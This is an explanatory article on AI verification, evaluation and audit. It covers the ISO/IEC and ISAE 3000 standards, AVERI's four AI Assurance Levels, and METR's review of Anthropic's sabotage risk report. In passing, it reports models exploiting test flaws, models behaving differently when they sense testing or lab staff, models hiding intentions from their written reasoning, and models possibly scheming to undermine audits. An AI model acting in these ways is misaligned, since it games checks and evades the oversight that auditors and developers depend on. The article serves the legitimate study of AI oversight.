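# Third-party AI verification bodies: what they do and how they differ from evaluators, regulators and safety research labs

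## What it means to verify an AI system, and who else examines one

A third-party AI verification body is an organisation that checks a claim about an AI system, or about the company that built it, and states a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. The claim may concern the system (a filter stops most dangerous requests), its training (it used less than a certain amount of computing power) or the company's conduct (staff followed the written safety policy). The body is a third party because it neither made the claim nor uses the product. Accountants and product-testing laboratories have long done comparable work, but in AI the work is new and people use its main terms loosely. In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators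 test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Auditors and evaluators do different jobs, but a company could keep the pledge by hiring either.

The call for such bodies goes back at least to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (April 2020), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, a report with nearly sixty authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. It argued that outsiders had no way to hold developers to the ethics principles they published. Airline passengers, by comparison, trust the laws, norms, technologies and institutions behind an aircraft rather than the manufacturer's publicity. The report asked developers for "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood other people can weigh with evidence and argument. This is looser than formal verification, which requires a mathematical proof that a technical claim holds. The first of the report's ten recommendations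 was a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party auditing. The auditor might be an independent body with government-backed powers to punish, a set of government agencies, or a private expert organisation, or the company might audit itself and publish some of the results. The report treated private auditing as a complement to regulation, not a substitute. It acknowledged that nobody had yet established good practice for auditing AI, and it left open who would pay.

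### Verification, evaluation, assessment and audit

Six years later the same lead author, by then at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), returned to the subject in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Evaluation is broader and includes any activity that measures, characterises or analyses an AI model or system, or the organisation that operates it, even if there is no claim to check. Assessment is the paper's umbrella term for evaluation, verification or both. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both. Assurance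 is how much confidence the examiner's conclusion justifies in people who did not see the evidence.

So an audit in this sense includes more than verification. The auditor of a frontier developer (a company whose general-purpose models are among the most capable) would verify the company's claims about safety and security, and would also evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Brundage and colleagues insist that both tasks require deep access to non-public information. Published test results often omit the exact test conditions, and an outsider cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding.

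Other organisations divide the field differently. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation as a particular test or measurement, and an assessment as the broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim. An assessment may draw on documents and interviews as well as tests. OpenAI's "assessment" is therefore close to "verification" in the 2026 audit proposal.

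Outside AI, the reference text for this kind of work is ISO/IEC 17029, *Conformity assessment*, the international standard for verification and validation bodies in any sector. ISO and IEC published it jointly in 2019 and confirmed it as current after a review in 2025. The standard defines verification as confirming a claim through objective evidence that the claim fulfils specified requirements. Those requirements can be detailed, or as general as freedom from material misstatement, where "material" means significant to the people who will use the claim.

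The standard is stricter than the AI vocabulary in that it limits verification to claims, meaning information that the client has declared in a form definite enough for consistent checking. Brundage and colleagues also let a verifier confirm a "property" that the client has not declared. After gathering evidence from documents, site visits, interviews or its own recalculation, the verification body decides whether the claim is confirmed and issues a verification statement giving that decision, with or without comments. The statement reflects only the situation on the day of issue. ISO/IEC also distinguish verification from testing, which characterises an object, from inspection, which examines it, and from certification, which attests that it conforms for a defined period.

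The standard is deliberately generic, and AI appears in the 2019 text only in a list of potential new applications. Verifiers use the standard with a "programme", a set of rules for one sector that specifies the definitions, the process steps and the skills a verifier needs.

ISO/IEC 17029 also distinguishes verification from validation. Verification applies to past events or results already obtained, and the verifier confirms that a claim about them is truthful. Validation applies to an intended future use or a projected outcome, so the validator can confirm only that the claim is plausible, after examining the assumptions, methods and limitations behind it. For example, a developer's claim that its filter stopped 96% of dangerous requests in October can be verified, but a claim that the filter will stop 96% after the next release can only be validated, however good the October results were.

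The distinction between verification and validation matters in AI because much of what people want to know about a new model is a prediction, such as whether it will stay safe once millions of strangers use it. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, nobody can verify a prediction. An examiner can verify the test results and validate the inference from them to how the model will behave in wider use, and a careful report would keep the two apart. *Frontier AI Auditing* has no separate glossary entry for validation. It deals with change over time by proposing that audit conclusions carry explicit conditions and lapse when the system changes so much that those conditions no longer hold.

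### Whose examiner, and how much confidence

"Third party" also has a precise meaning in ISO/IEC 17000, a companion vocabulary titled *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), which classifies examinations by the examiner's relation to the object. The object's provider performs a first-party activity, as when a developer tests its own model. Someone with a user's interest in the object performs a second-party activity, as when a hospital tests a model before buying it. A third-party examiner is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

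This scheme differs from ordinary usage in two ways. An outside consultant who acts on the developer's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, and regulators who protect consumers are among the examples of second parties because they represent users' interests. A fee does not by itself turn a third party into a first party. The 2020 vocabulary defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and ISO/IEC 17029 treats financial self-interest as a threat to impartiality that the body has to manage. A verification body can also be part of the company that makes the claim, since ISO/IEC 17029 applies equally to internal bodies.

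Accountants have the most developed language for describing how much confidence a conclusion deserves. Their standard for examining things other than past financial accounts is ISAE 3000, *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Every engagement under the standard has at least three parties: the one responsible for the subject matter, the practitioner who examines it, and the intended users of the report. The practitioner can give one of two levels of assurance.

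Reasonable assurance is the higher level. The practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states an opinion in positive form: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." Limited assurance rests on fewer procedures, perhaps with more questions to staff and less testing, and leaves a greater risk of error. The practitioner states the conclusion in negative form: on the evidence obtained, "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material misstatement. The practitioner must also state in the report that this assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. Limited assurance can range from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable, so a reader has to check the summary of the work to judge how much assurance a particular report provides.

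Even reasonable assurance is not certainty because, according to the IAASB, practitioners test selectively and exercise judgement, and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a longer scale for AI, with four "AI Assurance Levels". Some professional work gives no assurance at all. For example, an accountant who carries out procedures agreed with the client and reports the factual findings without a conclusion has not performed an assurance engagement. Much AI testing looks more like this than like an audit.

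*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) argues that the AI field should use this language instead of reinventing it. Brown writes from the audit firm BABL AI, which has a commercial interest in the answer, but supports the argument with a real case. The European Commission used ISAE 3000 as the benchmark in its rules for compulsory audits of very large online platforms, and asked for reasonable assurance. According to Brown, the framework held up, and auditors could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had documented its systems, but they struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved because there were hardly any agreed criteria. An auditor cannot check the claim that a system is fair without a specific criterion, such as a stated tolerance for differences in selection rates between groups. Brown also notes that an AI system can answer the same question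 differently each time, a problem accountancy never had to face, and that there is no settled rule for how many answers make a sufficient sample.

### Four jobs

A verifier checks an AI system against a claim or requirement set by someone else, then reports its conclusion to people who will mostly never see the evidence. Because these readers can't repeat the work, they need reasons to trust the verifier. ISO/IEC 17029 therefore covers threats to impartiality in detail: a financial stake in the answer, a review of one's own earlier work, or so much familiarity with a client that trust replaces evidence. In the standard, "consultancy" means taking part in establishing the claim. A verifier may explain requirements and methods in general terms, but if it designs a client's filter or tells the client how to fix it, it has helped shape what it will judge.

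An evaluator measures what an AI model can do or how it misbehaves, typically by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing the responses; some evaluators study a company's safety procedures instead. Reaching a finding can take a lot of judgement. When the nonprofit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the first pass suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. Working conditions also matter. The nonprofit SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release, though under the voluntary standard it follows, 20 or more are often necessary. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn much from results beyond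 the specific settings of the test.

Within the limits of its statute, a regulator can make rules, demand information and punish, and a company cannot escape its oversight by declining to renew a contract. Nothing a private verifier writes binds anyone unless a law, a contract or a customer gives it effect. Regulators can also depend on verifiers, since a regulator may lack the staff to examine every company and may order a company to hire an outside examiner. Brundage and colleagues describe auditing as a complement to regulation because auditors need meaningful standards to audit against and companies need strong incentives to comply with them.

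A safety research lab studies unanswered questions about why models fail and how to detect and prevent those failures. It chooses its own questions and writes mainly for other researchers. Redwood Research, which works on the risk that people lose control of AI systems, is an example. These labs also work on the testing methods that everyone else depends on. One current worry is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently as a result. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where the models believe that nobody is watching or controlling them. If he is right, evaluators' measurements and verifiers' evidence both become less reliable until researchers find a remedy.

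One organisation may do several of these jobs. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Such overlaps have a practical reason. Brown observes that the firms best able to examine AI systems technically often lack training in assurance, while firms with that training lack the technical depth. The combination of most concern is when a lab helps to build a safeguard and later verifies a claim about it, which ISO/IEC 17029 lists as self-review.

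### One filter, four examiners

A hypothetical example shows how much the jobs differ, even on the same facts. A developer claims that its filter let through under 5% of dangerous requests last month. A verifier can check this claim because it is about the past. Before counting anything, the verifier has to establish what makes a request dangerous, whether a partial answer counts as "let through", and which version of the filter was running. It then draws 400 dangerous requests at random from the month's very large set of records and finds that 16 got through.

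That is 4%, and it is tempting to stop there. But a different 400 would have given a somewhat different count. The verifier therefore asks how high the true rate could be and still produce a result this good with reasonable probability. If the true rate is p, the number let through in the sample follows a binomial distribution with 400 trials. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a count of 16 or fewer would turn up only 5% of the time:

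P(X ≤ 16 | n = 400, p) = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.06.

The data are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, above the claimed 5%. A filter that let through exactly 5% would do this well or better by luck in about one sample in five. To confirm the claim at this standard of proof, the verifier would have needed no more than 12 failures in 400, or the same 4% rate in a sample of roughly 1,400.

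The verifier reports that the evidence does not confirm the claim, not that the claim is false, because the true rate could just as well be 3%. It would then ask for a larger sample, which the developer might refuse to supply. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who cannot get sufficient evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. An adverse conclusion would require a judgement that the claim is materially wrong. The developer might prefer to change the claim to "under 7%", which the existing sample would support. If the verifier suggests that wording itself, it begins to act as a consultant.

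The 95% is a convention that neither standard prescribes. The IAASB says the level of assurance is not ordinarily suited to being expressed as a number. A practitioner engaged for limited assurance might arguably look at the same 16 failures and report that nothing had come to its attention to contradict the claim. Both reports could be honest, but a reader who saw only their headlines would think they disagreed. This is a good reason to fix the threshold, the sample size and the level of assurance before anyone opens the records.

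An evaluator with no claim to check would report a rate of 4%, with a 95% interval from a little over 2% to a little over 6%, without testing it against a 5% threshold. It would probably also break the figure down by subject, language or conversation length. It might doubt that a random sample of ordinary traffic is the right thing to measure. OpenAI argue that a test of safeguards should match the adversary, and cite a case in which expert testers from Britain's AI Security Institute found a single attack pattern that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided. The developer's claim would still be true if its filter stopped 96% of what ordinary users send but almost nothing from a skilled attacker.

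A regulator could act on either result, if the law gave it the power. It might order the larger sample that the developer refused, forbid the developer to advertise the 5% figure until someone confirms it, or require a fix by a set date. It could also decide that 5% is too high. On a service that receives 100,000 dangerous requests a month, a 4% rate would mean 4,000 answers the model should not have given. The verifier doesn't judge how many such answers the public should tolerate, because it took the 5% figure from the developer.

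A research lab would care more about the 16 requests than about the rate. Perhaps 11 of them hide the dangerous part inside a translation exercise, which would suggest that the filter responds to the wording of a request rather than its purpose. The lab would write new requests on that pattern, see how many get through, try a different filter design, and check whether the improvement holds against attacks that the designers had not seen. It might publish the method without naming the developer.

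## AVERI and its four levels of audit

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a US nonprofit that designs and promotes audits of the companies building the most capable AI systems. It launched in January 2026 alongside *Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper that supplied several of the definitions above. Its founder, Miles Brundage, worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Fortune (2026) described its founding idea as the principle that AI companies shouldn't judge their own work.

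AVERI is closer to a think tank than to a verification body, which would take on clients and issue a statement about each client's claim. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that "We're not trying to be the auditors exactly", although the institute planned some pilot audits to show how the work could be done. It mostly produces research, tools and draft rules for other people's audits. One of its tools, BenchRisk, scores the quality of benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. An auditor could run it on a company's internal tests and publish the score while keeping the tests secret.

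AVERI also works on standards. It is a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and its staff helped write the forum's first standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose information such as conflicts of interest and limits on their access. Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" for audits, which would settle practical questions such as when a company should open its training process to auditors and whether auditors should work on company laptops. As of September 2026, AVERI's director of standards was Patricia Paskov, a co-author of the January paper.

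The paper is a proposal, and most of its authors do not vouch for every claim in it. Several of them work at organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could supply the audits it recommends. No single donor provides a majority of AVERI's funding.

### What an audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine four kinds of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or help with biological weapons
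- unintended system behaviour, from deleting a user's files to escaping human control
- information security, including theft of a model or of customers' data
- "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

The paper tested its list against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered all of them except cases that involved no frontier system, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and cases in which the harm was small. It deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, since these are hard to trace to one company's conduct. The list is still broader than some laws. According to the paper, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier developers, do not cover the social risks at all.

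The paper's most distinctive proposal is to audit the whole company. An auditor could test a popular chatbot thoroughly and report accurately that it is well controlled, yet leave readers with a false picture of the company that runs it. The paper calls this an abstraction error and describes four ways to make one. First, the company may have a riskier model elsewhere, such as an internal research version with wider permissions than the public product. Second, it may loosen a filter or connect a new tool a week after the test, so the result no longer describes what customers use. Third, components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request in a chat but help with it as part of software that chains many steps. Fourth, a thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from a poorly guarded training server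 and run the model without any of the public service's safeguards.

To avoid these errors, a lead auditor would examine the company's models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. A large amount of unexplained computing may point to an undisclosed model. Examining governance helps the auditor judge how far to trust the other evidence, for example by finding out who wrote a safety document and whether that person was under pressure to approve a launch. Brundage made the same case for auditing organisations on the *Scaling Laws* podcast in April 2026 (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

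### Access, independence and expiry

Auditors need more access for audits that are meant to give more confidence. At a minimum, they need "black-box" access, which means sending requests to a model and reading the answers. Deeper access would let them inspect the model's internal workings, retrain it, or test a version without guardrails to learn what could happen if the guardrails failed. Auditors would also see incident reports, decision logs and records of computing use. To protect trade secrets, the company could make auditors work on its premises or divide the most sensitive material among members of the team. The company should not see the auditors' tests, because it could then train the model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues say that if the company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should infer that the withheld information is unfavorable, as financial auditors do.

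Auditors may find it easier to get documents than access to people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. The paper does provide for interviews, but at its lowest audit level they are few and mainly cover who reports to whom.

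The paper borrows from accountancy to keep auditors independent. It recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company they examine, and that people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction, observe a cooling-off period. It also recommends standard contract terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, and calls for ways of paying auditors that do not leave them dependent on the companies they examine. Some of these rules fit the AI industry badly. In other fields, a client that supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees counts as a threat to its independence, but there are so few frontier developers that a specialist firm would struggle to stay below that line. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher threshold, and that recent employees of a developer could serve as narrowly focused subcontractors.

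Subcontracting is also meant to address the shortage of expertise. Krywko reports Chiodo's view that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. Few organisations could assemble such a team alone. Under the paper's scheme, one lead auditor would hire specialists, in biosecurity for instance, and take responsibility for the whole result.

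Under AVERI's proposal, some audit findings would expire sooner than others. The auditor would reassess slow-changing areas, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, and do an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor the settings that can change overnight. Each certificate would name the model version and safety configuration it covers, and any material change would suspend or downgrade it until someone had reviewed the change. AVERI's paper acknowledges that the field has not agreed on how large a change must be to count as material.

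The final report would state what the auditor did and did not examine, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasons for them, and any recommended fixes. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report. The public would receive a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. Before publication, the company could correct factual errors in the report and fix problems the auditor had found, so a favourable report may reflect fixes made after the audit began.

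### The four levels

The AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, indicate how much confidence an audit supports. They are not safety grades, since an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The table condenses the scheme of Brundage and colleagues. Each level includes the access allowed at lower levels.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
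|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
| Access to systems | Black-box use of several model versions; the models' written reasoning; power to switch safety filters on and off | Partial view of the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use | Full view of the internals of all models; training data; automated monitoring | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; checks on the hardware itself |
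| Access to the organisation | Written statements, an organisation chart and a few interviews | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents; interviews across several departments | Authority to examine any system, process or decision; relevant internal messages | Several separately chosen audit teams; inspections at short notice |
| What the auditor takes on trust | Most of what the company states | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving it | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has a wholly new way to cheat |
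| What the conclusion can claim | The auditor found no glaring problem in one system | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | The company has kept to an agreed limit, even allowing for attempts to evade it |

The levels differ in how an auditor would check the claim from the earlier example, that a developer's filter let through under 5% of dangerous requests. At AAL-1, the auditor would test the filter but largely accept the company's word about the records it handed over. At AAL-2, the auditor would draw its own sample and check that customers get the same filter it tested. At AAL-3, the auditor could search the company for another product that runs without the filter. Only an AAL-4 audit would be designed to catch forged records.

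AAL-1 resembles the accountants' limited assurance, even in its wording. The paper's sample conclusion is that in three weeks the auditor "found no evidence" that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The paper acknowledges that some professions would not call this an audit. The higher levels match accountancy less closely. ISAE 3000 grades only how sure the practitioner is, while the AAL scale also covers more at higher levels, from one system at the lowest to the whole company at the highest. A reader therefore can't tell from the AAL number alone how sure an auditor is about one narrow claim.

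The authors surveyed the field as of December 2025 and put the best current practice at AAL-1. Most outside evaluators then had the same access as any paying customer. They tested models far more often than they examined how companies manage risk, and they worked under confidential contracts that varied from case to case. Their results were snapshots, since companies often updated systems without letting outsiders assess the new versions. The authors would count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 assessments.

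The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It projected that AAL-2 would become achievable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible. Its tentative dates for achieving them were early and late 2027, respectively, assuming that heavy investment began soon. As a very rough estimate, an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Those sums are small for a frontier developer. The obstacles at the top two levels are mainly technical, and most come from one requirement.

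### Ruling out deception

At the two lower levels, an auditor may catch mistakes and carelessness but is unlikely to catch a company that sets out to mislead it. To rule out deception, the auditor would have to show that the company has left out nothing important. This is much harder than checking what the company has provided, because the auditor must prove that something does not exist.

One approach is compute accounting. The auditor adds up all the computing the company's chips could have done, subtracts the work it can confirm, and asks what someone could have done with the remainder. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. If the auditor can confirm 8.7 million, then 300,000 are unexplained, enough to run 10,000 chips for a month. The auditor can rule out any secret training run larger than that, but not a smaller one.

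The calculation also depends on knowing how many chips there are and what the confirmed work really was. AAL-4 would therefore include surprise visits to data centres, and auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering. "Proof-of-training" techniques would let a company show that a given model came from the training run it declared. These measures still leave gaps, because some of the most dangerous acts use almost no computing. For example, an employee can switch off a safety feature or carry a model's weights out on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying rewards to whistleblowers, who may know about acts that no instrument could detect.

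The auditor may also have to allow for deception by the AI system. The January 2026 paper estimated that it would be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme in sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. In August, researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to, giving more cautious answers to people who seem to work at AI labs. The effects were small on average, but they matter directly for AAL-1, where the auditor reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Older models sometimes revealed in this reasoning that they had recognised the person. In newer ones "that's actually no longer visible", Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt told Krywko.

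AAL-4, which the paper calls "treaty-grade", takes its standard of proof from arms control. It is for parties so suspicious of each other that they would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high, such as rival governments. If the United States and China agreed on basic safety rules for AI, each would assume that the other might cheat, and neither would accept a report that took the other's honesty for granted. An audit team might need members from several countries, security clearances and government backing. According to the paper, the most capable systems might one day justify AAL-4 within a single country too. The paper acknowledges that it does not work through the political difficulties of bringing audits to China.

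Arms inspectors also face a conflict between transparency and security, since the facts that would reassure a rival are often mixed up with secrets. Cryptography may help through zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about private data is true without revealing the data. A developer could publish a tamper-evident digital fingerprint of its model, then prove that the model it is running matches the fingerprint and has some agreed property. Such proofs currently take too much computing power for large models. A related method lets outsiders run tests inside a sealed part of a chip so that neither side sees the other's secrets. It has worked in a trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

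In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, which co-hosted the event. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, urged the US government to speed up verification technology so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements. They are unsure whether slowing AI development would be wise, but want the tools to exist in case it becomes necessary.

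### An auditor of auditors

Outsiders can't easily tell a careful audit from a careless one, since both may end in the same one-page summary. Accountancy had this problem in the early 2000s, when the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that oversees the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets.

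Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. It would set standards for auditors, accredit them, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who fail. In serious cases it could fine an auditor or refer it for prosecution or other enforcement. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access and comparing their conclusions. The body would be private, so that it could pay more than a government agency and revise its rules faster, but the government would have the final say over its standards. To guard against capture, they want many of its board members to come from outside both the AI and the auditing industries. They also suggest that several governments share the power to appoint and remove members.

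A body with those powers would need legislation. Until one exists, the authors want companies, donors and insurers to pay for independent reports, at least quarterly, on how good the available audits are. Brundage expects AVERI to do some of this itself, using "soft pressure" in place of legal authority. AVERI could then be helping to write the standards, running pilot audits under them and judging how well other auditors follow them. That overlap is manageable while the field is tiny but would be awkward for a permanent watchdog.

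The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a similar proposal, calling for a body that would fund evaluators as well as accredit them. It objects that safety claims about AI still rest on evaluations that companies either produce themselves or buy from vendors they have chosen. Overseeing auditors' work would not, by itself, stop companies from choosing their own auditors.

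The accounting precedent also has weaknesses. The paper itself acknowledges that since the reforms, financial auditing has continued to struggle with conflicts of interest and with a focus on procedure that can miss larger problems. The public still tends to believe that an audit guarantees there is no fraud, which auditors do not promise.

### Missing standards and box-ticking

The trade association NetChoice (2026) argued against compulsory audits in May 2026, in testimony against an Illinois bill that would require them from 2028. The bill would require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but NetChoice said that none exist for the safety of frontier models, and that there are no recognised methods and no system for certifying auditors. It also argued that an auditor could not decide whether a company had avoided "unreasonable" risk when the law did not say how much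 risk was reasonable, for example whether a 0.1% or a 0.01% chance of catastrophe was acceptable.

NetChoice represents businesses and wanted the audit provisions removed, but its factual point is largely right. Krywko also found in September that no standard existed for a rigorous audit. Brundage and colleagues concede that no accepted set of criteria is detailed enough for one. They add that existing laws mostly require companies to have some kind of safety policy and specify little about its contents.

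They reply that auditors can begin with what companies have already said. If a developer's policy promises not to release a model until it has passed certain tests, an auditor can check whether the company ran the tests and whether it released the model anyway. This doesn't require a theory of acceptable risk. Auditors could also apply existing regulations and good industry practice, and experts could draft criteria for newer risks as experience builds up.

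This answers the claim that there is nothing to audit, but the drawback is that a company that promises little can pass easily, while one with a demanding policy may fail. Common minimum requirements would remove the incentive to promise little, and some are being developed. In June 2026 a US standards committee was seeking contributors to a standard for managing the risks of frontier AI, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026). Auditors could learn from such a standard what a company should be doing, but not necessarily how much evidence to collect. The standard would also not settle NetChoice's question about 0.1%, which is a political choice. The paper mentions a proposal that governments set the acceptable level of risk and leave private bodies to find ways of staying below it, but does not endorse it.

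Agreed standards would also carry a danger, because companies that know exactly what an auditor will check can work on passing the check and neglect the risk behind it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Standards bodies also tend to take years over revisions, while AI systems change within months. AVERI's paper therefore proposes fixing the goals of an audit and letting the methods change. Auditors would choose their own tests, keep them secret, and widen the inquiry if something looked wrong. They would also write down the criteria for success before seeing any results, so that neither side could change them afterwards.

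These are sensible precautions, but they all give the auditor more discretion, and the paper warns that loose rules let companies shop around for an auditor who will give them a favourable opinion. Its scheme can allow flexible methods only if someone checks the auditors, and the body that would do so does not yet exist.

Demand for audits is growing in the meantime. In early December 2026, the six companies that had signed the White House's voluntary pledge agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They set no date for finishing the audits. Under that wording, a company could keep its promise with an AAL-1 audit or something weaker. Brundage had warned at AVERI's launch against auditors producing many low-grade audits to meet unrealistic deadlines.

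A good audit may also change nothing. The proposed oversight body could punish a negligent auditor, but the paper gives neither it nor the auditor the power to make a developer fix a fault. The proposal relies on customers, insurers, investors and government buyers to react to a bad report, and on legislators to add legal requirements if that is not enough. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, doubts that outside testers can change what companies do "without a complementary suite of tools", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation, two of the industries the paper draws lessons from.

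## METR at Anthropic: from reviewing risk reports to working inside the company

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. AVERI's paper counted one of METR's reviews among the first AAL-1 assessments. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it examines, although they give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It is best known for evaluation rather than verification, in particular for measuring models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

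METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and became independent in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had only piloted informal pre-release tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and did not yet have formal arrangements with commitments about access. This corrected some people's assumption that METR had an official oversight role at the big AI companies.

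In 2025 METR took on work much closer to verification. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had begun writing risk reports. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose. Anthropic asked METR to judge whether the argument was sound.

### How METR reviews a risk report

Anthropic published its first risk report, a pilot, in October 2025, along with an internal review and an outside one from METR. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own, against their developers' wishes, in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. They judged the risk to be very low but not fully negligible. They wrote the report as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose.

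METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the procedure in an appendix. On 20 August Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft, including the passages it planned to cut from the public version and their replacements. The team could discuss the draft with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel, but at first could not share it with the rest of METR. Anthropic then provided other internal material: a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind its decision that Claude Opus 4 had not reached a certain autonomy threshold.

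METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it wanted to rely on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one and explain why. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous capability. Another was that Anthropic had told METR everything researchers would consider essential for judging how capable the model might be. Such answers are attestations, or formal statements by the developer that something is true. An assessor can cite an attestation, but its reliability depends on the company's honesty and knowledge.

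METR therefore tried to test the answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees read them, and asked to interview employees who had not yet read them, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR completed only one interview before finishing the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is very little evidence about a whole company.

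The checklist did expose one mistake. Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training has punished the model for writing such things down, it may have learned to leave them out, so their absence is weaker evidence that the model has no bad intentions. Anthropic first said that Opus 4's training had put negligible pressure of this kind on its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report. METR couldn't check everything this way. For example, it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into training Opus 4 than earlier models.

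In the written verdict, METR grades each important claim on three scales: whether Anthropic has presented the evidence clearly and completely, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees. It also labels its objections as minor, significant or critical. A significant objection creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not change the report's main conclusion, while a critical one probably does. METR made no critical objections in its reviews of October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026.

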